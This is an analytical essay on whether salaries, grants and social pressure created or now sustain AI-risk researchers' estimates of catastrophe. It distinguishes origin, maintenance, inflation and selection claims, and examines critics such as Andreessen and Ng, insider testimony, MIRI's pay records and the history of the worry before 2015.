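# Did incentives create AI researchers' fear of catastrophe, or do they now keep it going?

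## What the accusation says and the four claims inside it

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a disaster about as permanent, caused by advanced artificial intelligence. Some researchers make a career of studying how likely it is and how to prevent it, and many of them think the chance is high. Critics say these researchers hold this view because they benefit from it. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published on the site of his venture capital firm a16z, Marc Andreessen wrote of the profession, "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

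Others have since made similar charges from different political positions. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2025) wrote about "the psychology behind some of the fear mongering". Richard Seymour, writing from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that insiders who warn of extinction are implying that their own work is "maximally important". The charge became much more common after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and found that several lines of attack on people who warn about AI jumped right after the resignation. He summarizes one of them as the charge of a "bought-and-paid-for influence campaign". Johnston sides with the accused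 and thinks the description fits the accusers equally well, but he grants that many of the groups warning about AI have plenty of money.

Some of these critics mean that the researchers are lying. That charge needs its own evidence, such as private messages that contradict public statements. Andreessen accuses part of the profession of lying, but says of the true believers, "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". The more interesting charge is that rewards have shaped what sincere researchers believe without their noticing.

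### The researchers and their estimates

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the core of the field as a circle of nonprofits and "a small world". The nonprofits include METR, which measures what AI models can do, and the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts. For example, Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit and now sits on OpenAI's board. Other researchers work inside the AI companies, and a few prominent ones made their names in academic computer science long before they turned to AI's dangers.

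An estimate is the probability that a person gives to AI catastrophe. People in the field often call it p(doom). *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, by the journalist Jesse Singal, explains the term as the probability that the machines humans are building will doom the species. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), lists estimates of 10% to 50% from Hinton, about 80% from Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, and "50/50" from Christiano.

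These figures do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger's has a ten-year limit, while Christiano's covers the period shortly after AI systems reach human level, whenever that happens, if it does. Two people with different numbers may therefore agree about the danger, and a high number is not by itself a sign of distortion. People whose job is not AI risk also give substantial estimates. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in general, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or comparably severe disempowerment at 10% or more.

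### Incentives and motivated reasoning

An incentive is a salary, a grant, status or a sense of belonging that a person gains or keeps by holding a view. Andreessen's essay touches on all of these. He mentions salaries and grants for people who "foster AI panic", suggests that some builders of AI warn about it to claim credit for the importance of their work, and calls the community a cult. A researcher's wage gives her no incentive to be alarmed if she would earn the same whatever she concluded, but it does if her employer would let doubters go.

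Incentives can also push people towards too little alarm. METR refuses money from the AI companies, but it acknowledged in May 2026 that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people who work there. A staff member told Mother Jones that the group wants to minimise pressure from "professional, material, or social connections to frontier labs". Critics of METR's ties worry that it will go easy on Anthropic, whose cooperation it needs.

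Money and status sometimes give the same person opposite incentives. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI when he left in 2024, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity, and that Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Coxon's resignation thread had 173 million views by Johnston's count. He therefore had a financial reason to keep quiet and a reason to speak out for the attention, and looking at only one of these incentives doesn't show why he believes what he does.

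Optimists have incentives as well. The newsletter Disconnect answered Andreessen's essay by noting that hopeful talk about AI raises the value of AI companies.

The usual explanation for how an incentive changes someone's mind is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. The standard account is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 review of the experiments, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda defines motivation broadly, as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task", and separates two kinds of goal.

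People with an accuracy goal want the right answer. In experiments that Kunda reviews, subjects who expected to have to justify their judgments, or to be evaluated by others, thought harder and made fewer errors. Among other things, they relied less on an arbitrary starting figure when they judged probabilities. People with a directional goal want a particular answer, and the critics have this kind of goal in mind. Such people search their memory for facts and rules that favour the answer they want, and may combine these into new theories that support it. Kunda's example is a student who wants to believe that she will do well at university and so recalls more of her past successes than of her failures. She doesn't feel that she is cheating, because she doesn't notice that she has consulted only part of what she knows. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrows.

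Kunda stresses that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that might persuade a dispassionate observer, and that strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike. So a researcher whose friends and salary favour alarm cannot simply choose to be alarmed. She can remember worrying results more readily than reassuring ones, but she still needs enough worrying results to make a case. Rewards therefore seem to have the most influence where the evidence permits several answers, as it does on the probability of AI catastrophe. This makes motivated reasoning possible among AI risk researchers, and equally possible among their critics, but it does not show that it has happened in either group.

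Kunda also records an objection, raised since the 1970s, that many results that looked like wishful thinking arose because the flattering conclusion seemed more plausible to people, given what they already believed. Someone who has read a hundred alarming papers and three reassuring ones may give a high estimate of the risk without wanting any particular conclusion. Relying on such lopsided evidence is a fault, but it isn't motivated reasoning.

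### Four claims

"They believe it because they are paid to" can mean at least four things. Each concerns the belief (roughly, that AI catastrophe is likely enough to deserve serious work), the numerical estimate of how likely it is, or the make-up of the field.

The origin claim is that incentives caused the belief in the first place. A student might talk himself into fearing catastrophe because the people he most wants as friends fear it. Later he takes a job at a bank, loses touch with them and reviews the arguments impartially. He finds that they hold up, and settles on the probability of catastrophe that his evidence supports. His wish for friendship produced the belief but no longer sustains it or affects the probability he gives. If the field he left hires and keeps sceptics as readily as believers, the origin claim is true of him and the other three claims are false.

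The maintenance claim is that incentives now sustain the belief, whatever first caused it. Suppose a woman came to the view through reading, with nothing to gain from it, then joined a nonprofit and over ten years forgot most of the argument. She wouldn't be fired for doubting the view, but her colleagues would think less of her. Their respect now sustains her belief, and without it she would drift into having no opinion. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, which may be just what the evidence warrants, so the claim can be true of her without her estimate being too high. But she would be right by luck, and would probably be slow to notice if the evidence changed.

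The inflation claim is that incentives push a researcher's estimate of the risk above what their evidence supports. The researcher may have come to the belief honestly, and may be ready to keep it even if they lost their job and all their friends in the field. Suppose their evidence supports 5%, but they work among people who treat a high figure as a mark of seriousness, and after a few years they say 20% and mean it. Of the four claims, only this one directly entails that a researcher's own estimate is too high.

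The selection claim is that incentives decide who enters and stays in the field, without changing anyone's mind. Imagine that 100 people with nothing at stake read the same arguments. Twenty of them come away with an estimate of 30%, and the other eighty with 1%. The average over all of them is

(20 × 30% + 80 × 1%) / 100 = 6.8%.

Now funders offer salaries for work on the danger, and only the twenty want or get them. The average in the new field is 30%, more than four times as high, and every member arrived at that number before anyone offered a salary. An outsider who polled the field would learn what kind of person works in it, but rather little about what a careful reader tends to conclude. Experiments on motivated reasoning do not bear much on this claim. Kunda set aside most studies in which motives only affect which people or information someone seeks out, because her subject was the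 reasoning itself.

More than one of the claims may well be true of the same person, but evidence for or against one is not automatically evidence for or against another. Alexander, for instance, replies to critics of the AI companies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. If he is right, the companies did not create those leaders' worry, but they could still be sustaining it or raising the number.

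### Two invented researchers

Until about 2015, small nonprofits and a handful of donors supported work on AI catastrophe, and many of the people involved were unpaid. Large donors, first Elon Musk and later the foundation Open Philanthropy, then began funding grants and salaried jobs on a larger scale than before.

Two imaginary people illustrate what this change could have done. A was a student in 2012, and nobody paid her to think about AI. She came across the arguments in her spare time and they persuaded her. Since 2018 she has been paid by a nonprofit that works on AI risk. B had no view on the subject in 2019, when he took a funded job at a similar nonprofit because the work looked interesting. His colleagues and the reading he did there persuaded him within a year or so.

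A's salary cannot have caused a belief she held six years before it began, so the origin claim is false of her as far as pay goes. A weaker form could still be true, since a student with no income can want the approval of clever friends, and A might have found such friends in 2012. The maintenance and inflation claims could both be true of her, and money could have contributed to either from 2018. Suppose she said 10% in 2012 and says 40% now. AI has advanced enormously since 2012, which might justify the whole increase, but she has also spent eight years in a job where alarm is normal. We cannot tell from the two figures alone how much each of these contributed. Selection could explain why A is still in the field when others who agreed with her in 2012 have moved to other work, but not why she holds the belief.

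All four claims could be true of B. The origin claim seems the most natural, because without the job he might never have formed a view, but the job could have led him to the belief in two ways. It may have given him time to study the subject, much as a post in a malaria laboratory teaches people about malaria. Or he may have seen that colleagues who came to share the worry won more respect and better projects, and weighed the arguments accordingly. Only in the second case did an incentive cause the belief. If B would have kept his post and his standing even after concluding that the danger was small, neither was a reward for believing.

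Selection probably had little effect on B's entry, since he had no view when his employer hired him, although people who thought the subject silly are unlikely to have applied. It may have had more effect afterwards, if colleagues who arrived with him and stayed unpersuaded have since left. Maintenance and inflation could apply to B as well as A, but they are harder to check in his case because, unlike A, he has no estimate from before he was paid to compare with his present one.

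## The case that incentives raise the estimates

Andreessen builds his case on a story economists tell about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Devout Baptists campaigned for the ban because they believed alcohol was destroying society's morals, and bootleggers made fortunes selling illegal liquor. He thinks campaigns for new regulation tend to contain both kinds of people, and that the bootleggers often get what they want while the Baptists wonder what went wrong. His example is the reform of American banking after the 2008 crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks, but by his account the banks turned the new law to their advantage and are now much larger.

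In the AI version, the Baptists sincerely fear that AI will end humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a handful of AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source rivals. By this account, a salaried researcher could simply be a Baptist, naive at worst. But Andreessen adds that some apparent Baptists are probably bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI.

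He supports the addition with links, including one to the tax filings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI long before the subject was popular, and another to a page about a Stanford University report. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, objected that the people who produced the Stanford report already worked for the university, and that they had found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern. His objection seems right about Stanford, where a professor keeps her salary whether AI turns out to be dangerous or harmless. The argument about incentives fits MIRI better, since a nonprofit that exists to reduce a danger may have little use for an employee who decides that the danger isn't real.

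Andreessen says that he would not normally question people's motives, but he does so here because he finds the belief unscientific. He asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. This supports his argument better than the comparison with Prohibition does. If no observation could count against a belief, evidence has little influence on how strongly people hold it, so salaries and friends can have more. However, the same question applies to his own view. He holds that a machine isn't alive and so cannot want to kill anyone, any more than a toaster can, and he doesn't name an observation that would change his mind.

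Andreessen's remarks about a cult come closest to the claim that incentives inflate the estimates. Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* quotes him on the cult's "wealthy donors", who until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Andreessen thinks the cult is why some people who warn about AI sound so extreme. If he is right, joining it made their warnings more extreme, whatever first made them worry. But he doesn't document what any of them thought before they joined, and people with extreme views are also more likely to seek out a group that shares them.

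### How a mild warning could harden

Ng begins with direct incentives. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to put heavy regulatory burdens on their competitors. Some entrepreneurs use the supposed danger of their technology to interest investors, since something powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightening claims also attract attention easily and let companies and legislators present themselves as saviours. People who plan to sell compliance services gain from rules that make other firms need them, and Ng believes a prominent backer of SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, had such a conflict of interest. All of these incentives reward public statements, whether or not the speaker believes them.

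He then describes a process that could change a sincere person. He has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI and then, encouraged by some attention or praise, make stronger ones. After a few such steps, people feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias.

In this account, praise raises a researcher's estimate, and the wish to be consistent keeps it from falling. Suppose a lecturer who thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is 3% says on a panel that the danger deserves some thought, and a journalist calls her the next day. Over the following year she finds that audiences listen more closely when she sounds more worried, and she ends up saying 10%. Then some reassuring research comes out that would bring an impartial reader down to 2%. Because she has told so many people 10%, she looks for reasons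 why the research doesn't apply and keeps her figure. If this happens often, estimates should rise after bad news but not fall after good news.

Ng mainly describes how incentives inflate the fear, and at the end how they maintain it. The lecturer was already worried before anybody praised her, and he does not try to explain why. So the usual defence, that the founders of the field held the belief before there was money in it, does not refute him. Someone who became worried in 2003 for excellent reasons could still have raised their estimate from 10% to 50% because of the attention in 2023.

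The evidence for it is thin, however. Ng names nobody and gives no numbers. The escalation he saw could also be a response to the progress of AI, like the rise in the imaginary researcher A's estimate. People could also seem to escalate when no one had changed their mind. If journalists interviewed a hundred commentators and called back the ten most frightening, newspaper readers would see the warnings get worse from month to month while all hundred kept the same opinion. Sceptics also face pressure to stay consistent, since a professor who has called the danger science fiction for ten years has a lot to take back. Ng cautions that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says that he usually prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

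In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport accuses the AI companies of "doom trolling". He argues that if they believe their products could destroy the economy or the species, they should stop at once and put all their resources into stopping the other companies. If they don't believe it, he says, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few stockholders. Newport also discusses an Anthropic report that many people took for a call to pause AI development worldwide. He points out that Anthropic favoured slowing down only "if it were possible" and suggested that it would have to keep going for as long as the least cautious companies did.

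Newport's dilemma leaves out people who believe in the danger and have talked themselves into continuing the work. They may think that if they stop, someone more careless will take the lead. That argument could be correct, but it is also very convenient for a person with a good job at an AI company, so it is a natural place to look for motivated reasoning.

### What insiders have reported

Some people inside the field, who are best placed to notice this kind of pressure, have complained about it. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised their own field. They argued that its methods for studying existential risk, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, were not yet fit for purpose. In the 2024 book version, they added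 that the field's dominant approach fits the interests of elites who themselves contribute to the risk.

Cremer and Kemp said that their paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some senior scholars told them privately that criticizing leading figures might make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Some people tried to prevent publication, and Cremer and Kemp thought these people mainly feared offending funders. Others privately thanked them for writing what they would not have dared to write themselves. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fears about funding were warranted.

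Fear of this kind can raise estimates even among people who reason perfectly well. Take a reader who starts at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Twelve studies bear on the danger. Each of the six alarming ones should multiply her odds by 1.5, and each of the six reassuring ones should divide them by 1.5. If she reads all twelve, she ends where she began. But suppose that the authors of three reassuring studies, worried about their next grant, never write them up. She then has six alarming studies and three reassuring ones, and her odds become

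(1.5⁶ ÷ 1.5³) × 1/19 = 3.375/19 ≈ 0.18,

which is a probability of about 15%. She has tripled her estimate without a single mistake. The inflation claim is false of her, because 15% is what the evidence in front of her supports. The incentive worked on three other people, and it worked by keeping arguments out of circulation. It resembles the selection claim, except that it sorts arguments instead of researchers.

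These numbers are invented, and what happened to Cremer and Kemp fits them only loosely. Their paper was about definitions, values and methods, and did not set out to show that AI is safer than people think. Their experience suggests that some researchers hesitate to offend funders, but not whether those researchers would otherwise have argued that funders worry too much or too little. One funder replied to Cremer and Kemp that he would be excited to fund detailed criticism of the ideas they had attacked. His offer is some evidence that funders welcome criticism, but one friendly message may not reassure a researcher who fears for her grant, and she may keep quiet even if her fear is unfounded.

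Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, makes a newer complaint in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thinks that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up the technology that worried them, and that they reasoned badly along the way, justifying their projects by their expected effects on the far future. Because the future could go in many ways, he writes, it is easy to find a scenario in which one's own project helps, and outside incentives or a strong wish to matter can lead people to dwell on the scenarios that suit them.

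Ngo gives the example of the "overhang" argument, which holds that if AI progress slows while some resource such as computing power keeps accumulating, later progress will come in a dangerous jump, so it is safer to make progress now. He says people applied this to whichever part of AI development they wanted to defend speeding up, such as algorithms or investment, and assumed that some other bottleneck would limit the total. His history of WebGPT, which OpenAI built to let a language model browse the internet, shows the same habit. The researcher in charge described it as an alignment project on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. That description attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew billions of dollars into AI.

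Ngo also reports an incentive acting on himself. While writing the history, he found that he had voted strongly against an old post challenging the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. People rarely give this kind of testimony about their own judgment, and it is better evidence than a critic's guess about someone else's. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes him as saying that the community is still giving up clear thinking about politics for the sake of conformity.

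One reply to Ngo is that AI was much easier to make powerful than to make safe, and that talking about powerful AI was bound to attract people who wanted to build it. On that view, much of what he describes would have happened even if everyone had reasoned honestly.

Even if Ngo is right, the bias he describes doesn't push estimates up. It favours building AI and staying on good terms with the companies, and a person who fears alienating OpenAI has a reason to sound less worried. His history therefore supports the critics' claim that incentives can distort the judgment of clever, well-meaning people in this field, but gives little support to their claim that the result is too much alarm. Incentives might still raise some estimates indirectly. A safety researcher at an AI company needs the danger to be real, or her job is pointless, but she also needs it to be small or reducible enough that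 helping the company isn't monstrous. An estimate of 10% or 20% would suit her better than 0% or 90%, so her position could pull a very low estimate up and a very high one down.

### MIRI's payroll

Andreessen links to the tax filings of MIRI, which has for many years paid Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field. Yudkowsky helped to set up MIRI in 2000 and is now its chair and head researcher. He was warning of catastrophe long before large donors took an interest, so his later pay bears on whether incentives keep the fear going, not on whether they created it. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the filings by year. The figures below leave out benefits, which added between $10,000 and $19,000 to his pay in the years shown.

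| Year | Yudkowsky's pay | Donations to MIRI | MIRI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $103,120 | $1,237,556 | $947,787 |
| 2018 | $125,000 | $5,518,515 | $3,660,550 |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $25,771,321 | $6,805,494 |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $1,598,557 | $5,329,275 |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $1,200,992 | $6,882,810 |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $595,907 | $6,508,701 |

His pay rose almost sixfold in ten years, far more than prices did. Most of the increase came in 2023, when his pay tripled. The filings contain no explanation. He was already earning a six-figure salary in 2014, when the whole organisation spent less than a million dollars, so he had a comfortable living from this work before the large funders arrived.

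Yudkowsky would probably lose his salary if he changed his mind about the dangers of AI. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, lists explaining the existential risks of AI to newcomers, policymakers and the general public among the organisation's activities, and reports that three quarters of its spending went on salaries and benefits. It is hard to picture MIRI employing a head researcher who thought those risks were trivial. He chairs the board, though, which might protect him for a while, and with his reputation he could presumably earn a living elsewhere. He would also get a lot of attention if he publicly recanted.

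The other columns make it less clear that donors were paying for alarm. Donations fell by about 98% between 2021 and 2024, while Yudkowsky's pay rose. MIRI covered the difference from its reserves, which shrank from $29.6 million to $15.2 million. Perhaps the board thought he was worth more once AI had begun to attract the world's attention. Yudkowsky, the founder, was also not the only highly paid employee. ProPublica lists Edward Kmett at $599,902 for 2021, more than three times what Yudkowsky earned that year.

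The filings show that Yudkowsky now has more to lose by changing his mind than he had in 2014. Whether this affects what he believes is a separate question, and laboratory research on rewards introduced after people have formed a belief is more direct evidence on it than payroll records are.

### Which way the incentives push

Critics who discuss incentives usually mean those of people who disagree with them. The table below covers four groups. It is based mostly on how each group earns its living and who its colleagues are, and it doesn't measure how strongly these pressures affect anyone.

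| Group | Reasons to give a higher estimate | Reasons to give a lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grant-funded staff at AI risk nonprofits | The job depends on the danger; worried colleagues; fear of offending funders | Friends at AI companies; need for the companies' cooperation; funders want problems that money can reduce |
| AI company employees with equity | Safety work matters more if the danger is real; talk of powerful technology interests investors | A halt to AI development would cut the value of their shares; reluctance to criticise an employer; discomfort at building something deadly |
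| Tenured academics | Press attention; grants for work on AI risk | Colleagues who consider the subject science fiction; research money from industry |
| Critics with AI investments | Few, apart from the wish to make AI sound powerful | Regulation could lower the value of their investments; an audience of founders and investors |

Investors have the most lopsided incentives in the table. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and ten days after his essay came out, its website published *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), a conversation about why the free market should decide the future of AI. Disconnect pointed out that the same firm had been among the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before that market collapsed. If we should discount a researcher's warnings because of her salary, we should discount Andreessen's reassurances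 at least as heavily.

Tenured academics probably have the weakest financial incentive to raise or lower their estimates, but their younger colleagues are much more exposed to financial pressure. Cremer and Kemp described themselves as early-career researchers, and their senior colleagues warned them about funding, not about their existing jobs.

People also move between groups. MIRI's filings list Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, at about $150,000 a year from 2020 to 2022. He has worked for a nonprofit whose funding depends on people taking the danger seriously and for a company that would lose a great deal if governments acted on the danger. It is hard to say how either job affected his estimate.

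For grant-funded staff the pressure looks simple, since no danger means no grant. But a funder who wants to reduce the danger has to ask two questions: how likely the catastrophe is, and how much the work could help. Let p be the probability of catastrophe and r the share of that probability that a project could remove. The project then lowers the risk by

p × r.

A researcher who thinks that catastrophe is 90% likely and that her project could remove a thousandth of the risk is offering the funder a reduction of 0.09 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe. A colleague who puts the risk at 10% and hopes to remove a fiftieth of it is offering 0.2 points. If the share of the risk that a project could remove stayed fixed, a researcher would always gain by raising her estimate of the danger, as the critics suppose. But someone who thinks the problem is almost hopeless tends to give a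 high estimate of the danger and a low estimate of what her project can do about it, and may find it harder to get money than a colleague who is moderately worried and has a plan. A researcher under financial pressure might do better to exaggerate what her project can achieve than to exaggerate the danger.

A high p brings a researcher attention and praise more directly than it brings grants. Journalists who want a quotation ask how likely AI is to kill us, and seldom ask what fraction of that risk a given project would remove. Admirers on social media also respond mostly to the size of the number. This difference makes Ng's version of the charge more plausible than Andreessen's.

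## The case that the worry came before the money

Defenders of the field often argue that people feared AI catastrophe for decades before anyone could earn a good living from that fear, so money can't be why they feared it. Scott Alexander uses this argument to defend the leaders of AI companies. It also applies to the field's founders, who argued publicly that AI was dangerous before large donors arrived around 2015. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

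The timing is evidence against the claim that incentives caused the belief. How strong that evidence is depends on what each person said, when they said it, and what they stood to gain at the time. For some company leaders, the gap between the warning and the incentive is short. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he co-founded OpenAI later that year. He may already have been thinking about starting a company when he wrote it. The statements of the field's founders are much older.

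### From Turing to Yudkowsky

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline of early ideas about the danger. He was running the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit now called MIRI, so he had an interest in showing that its worries had a long history, but anyone can check the quotations. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control.

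I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, worked out how this might happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

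In 1965 Good was mostly in favour of building an ultraintelligent machine, though people often list him among the early worriers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on building one early. Barrat explains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good thought problems like the nuclear arms race were too hard for humans to solve alone. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, which people who quote him tend to leave out.

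Good changed his mind late in life. In 1998, when he was 82, a society of computer engineers gave him an award and asked him for a biographical note. He wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks that Good's assistant was probably the only other person who knew about it. It is hard to see what incentive Good had, since he was a celebrated professor of statistics, already had the award, and told almost no one. He did not say how likely he thought extinction was.

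Bostrom (2002), writing for a larger audience in *Existential Risks*, defined existential risks as threats that could cause our extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. He wrote that some of the gravest had gone "almost unrecognized". According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a biographical chapter about him, he wrote as early as 2001 that machine intelligence might one day stop humanity from reaching the future he hoped for.

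Like Good, Yudkowsky at first wanted superhuman AI. He helped set up the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring it about sooner, but came to fear it over the next few years as he decided that making such a system share human values would be very difficult. He and his colleagues did not immediately give up on building it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and went on to lead Open Philanthropy, recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that the Institute's staff used to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

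If the Institute's first donors were paying for a conclusion, Yudkowsky reached the opposite one. On the other hand, his new view made his work more important, because plenty of people wanted to speed up AI but hardly anyone was trying to stop it from killing us.

### Estimates before 2015

Few of these early writers gave a numerical estimate of the danger. The first useful figures come from an informal survey about disasters before 2100, which participants filled in at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, so half the respondents gave a higher figure and half a lower one.

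| Cause of death, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic (the largest) | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. Respondents gave war a 30% chance of killing a billion people but only a 4% chance of killing everyone, whereas their two figures for AI were the same. They seem to have thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone.

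Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. People tend to give higher probabilities when a questionnaire lists dangers one by one, and to overrate events that come to mind easily. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, which can raise the median a lot if some of the people who left a blank meant zero. If five people answer 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median is 5%, but counting two blanks as zeros lowers it to 3%. People who travel to a conference about global catastrophes also probably take them more seriously than most people do.

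Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave an estimate with a much wider range in an interview for the website LessWrong, where many of the field's early members met. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates the interview to 2011, a year after DeepMind was formed. Legg gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would exist by 2028. He put the chance that badly made AI would lead to human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He still ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

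Legg wasn't asking for a grant when he said that the problem needed much more money. He added that money alone was unlikely to help much and might make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, and that serious study of the danger would stay on the fringe until people expected human-level AI within their own lifetimes. He had once won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. But by 2011 he was building a company whose product he thought might kill everyone, which gave him at least as much reason to play the danger down as to play it up.

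Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) shows how the subject sounded to outsiders. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, had told a physics conference in Copenhagen that AIs superior to us would wipe us out, and that he wished more people would think about it. The physics blogger gently teased him, noting that other people worry about being late for lunch. Tallinn was already rich and had little to gain from an audience of physicists.

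People at the Singularity Institute and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford gave higher figures than many outsiders assumed. Karnofsky had expected them to argue that even a minute chance of catastrophe was enough reason to act. Around 2014, when he got to know them better, he found that they expected to defend a relatively high probability for the key scenarios, though this might sometimes mean "at least 1%" or "at least 10%". These figures overlap with the lower end of the estimates researchers give today, so 10% is not a number that only a salaried person would give.

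### When the money arrived

The table below sets out the funding. The MIRI figure comes from its tax filings.

| Year | Funding |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The Singularity Institute opens with the support of a few donors |
| 2014 | MIRI, its successor, receives $1.2 million in donations |
| 2015 | Elon Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, for research grants; Open Philanthropy adds money to the same programme |
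| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes the risks of advanced AI a major priority |

Musk's gift was about eight times what MIRI had raised in the whole previous year. In May 2016, Open Philanthropy announced advanced AI as a new priority in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016). It described this as a larger "bet" than it was placing on any other cause, but not necessarily in funding, because it wasn't sure it would find very large opportunities that year.

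All of the statements from Turing's to Legg's came before 2015, some by half a century. Musk and Tallinn also do not fit the critics' account well, because a donor who believes in the danger gives money away rather than earning it, though he may get admiration in return.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky's case is the most useful because he left dated documents from when he was still sceptical and later helped decide where a great deal of money went.

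He first heard the arguments in 2007, from people who would later join the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He enjoyed the topic, and accepted that very powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would be friendly. But hardly any relevant experts endorsed the Institute's views, so he assumed the experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish.

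In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, and that the Institute was nonetheless not a good place to donate. A reader, Nick Beckstead, argued in the comments that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly cut existential risk by one part in a billion, which he considered well worth paying for. Karnofsky answered that he had no sense of how likely the Institute was to succeed, and that it would be foolish to invest in a story with no serious empirical grounding merely because its stakes were huge.

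Two years later Karnofsky (2012) published a long critique of the Institute on LessWrong, where its supporters would read it. He called the Institute's argument for its work "both wrong and poorly argued", and thought withholding money from it would probably serve its mission better than donating.

His main objection was that the Institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps shows the best route and leaves the driver to decide, whereas an agent would pick the route and drive. Karnofsky thought people could build very intelligent tools that would be far safer than agents, even agents whose designers had tried hard to give them good goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the Institute built such an agent and a hundred of the world's best minds had checked a proof of its friendliness.

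He already thought the danger deserved serious discussion, and found the reduction of existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy", so he was never a sceptic in the sense that Andreessen is. He doubted whether the Institute's picture of the danger was right and whether anyone could usefully spend money on the problem.

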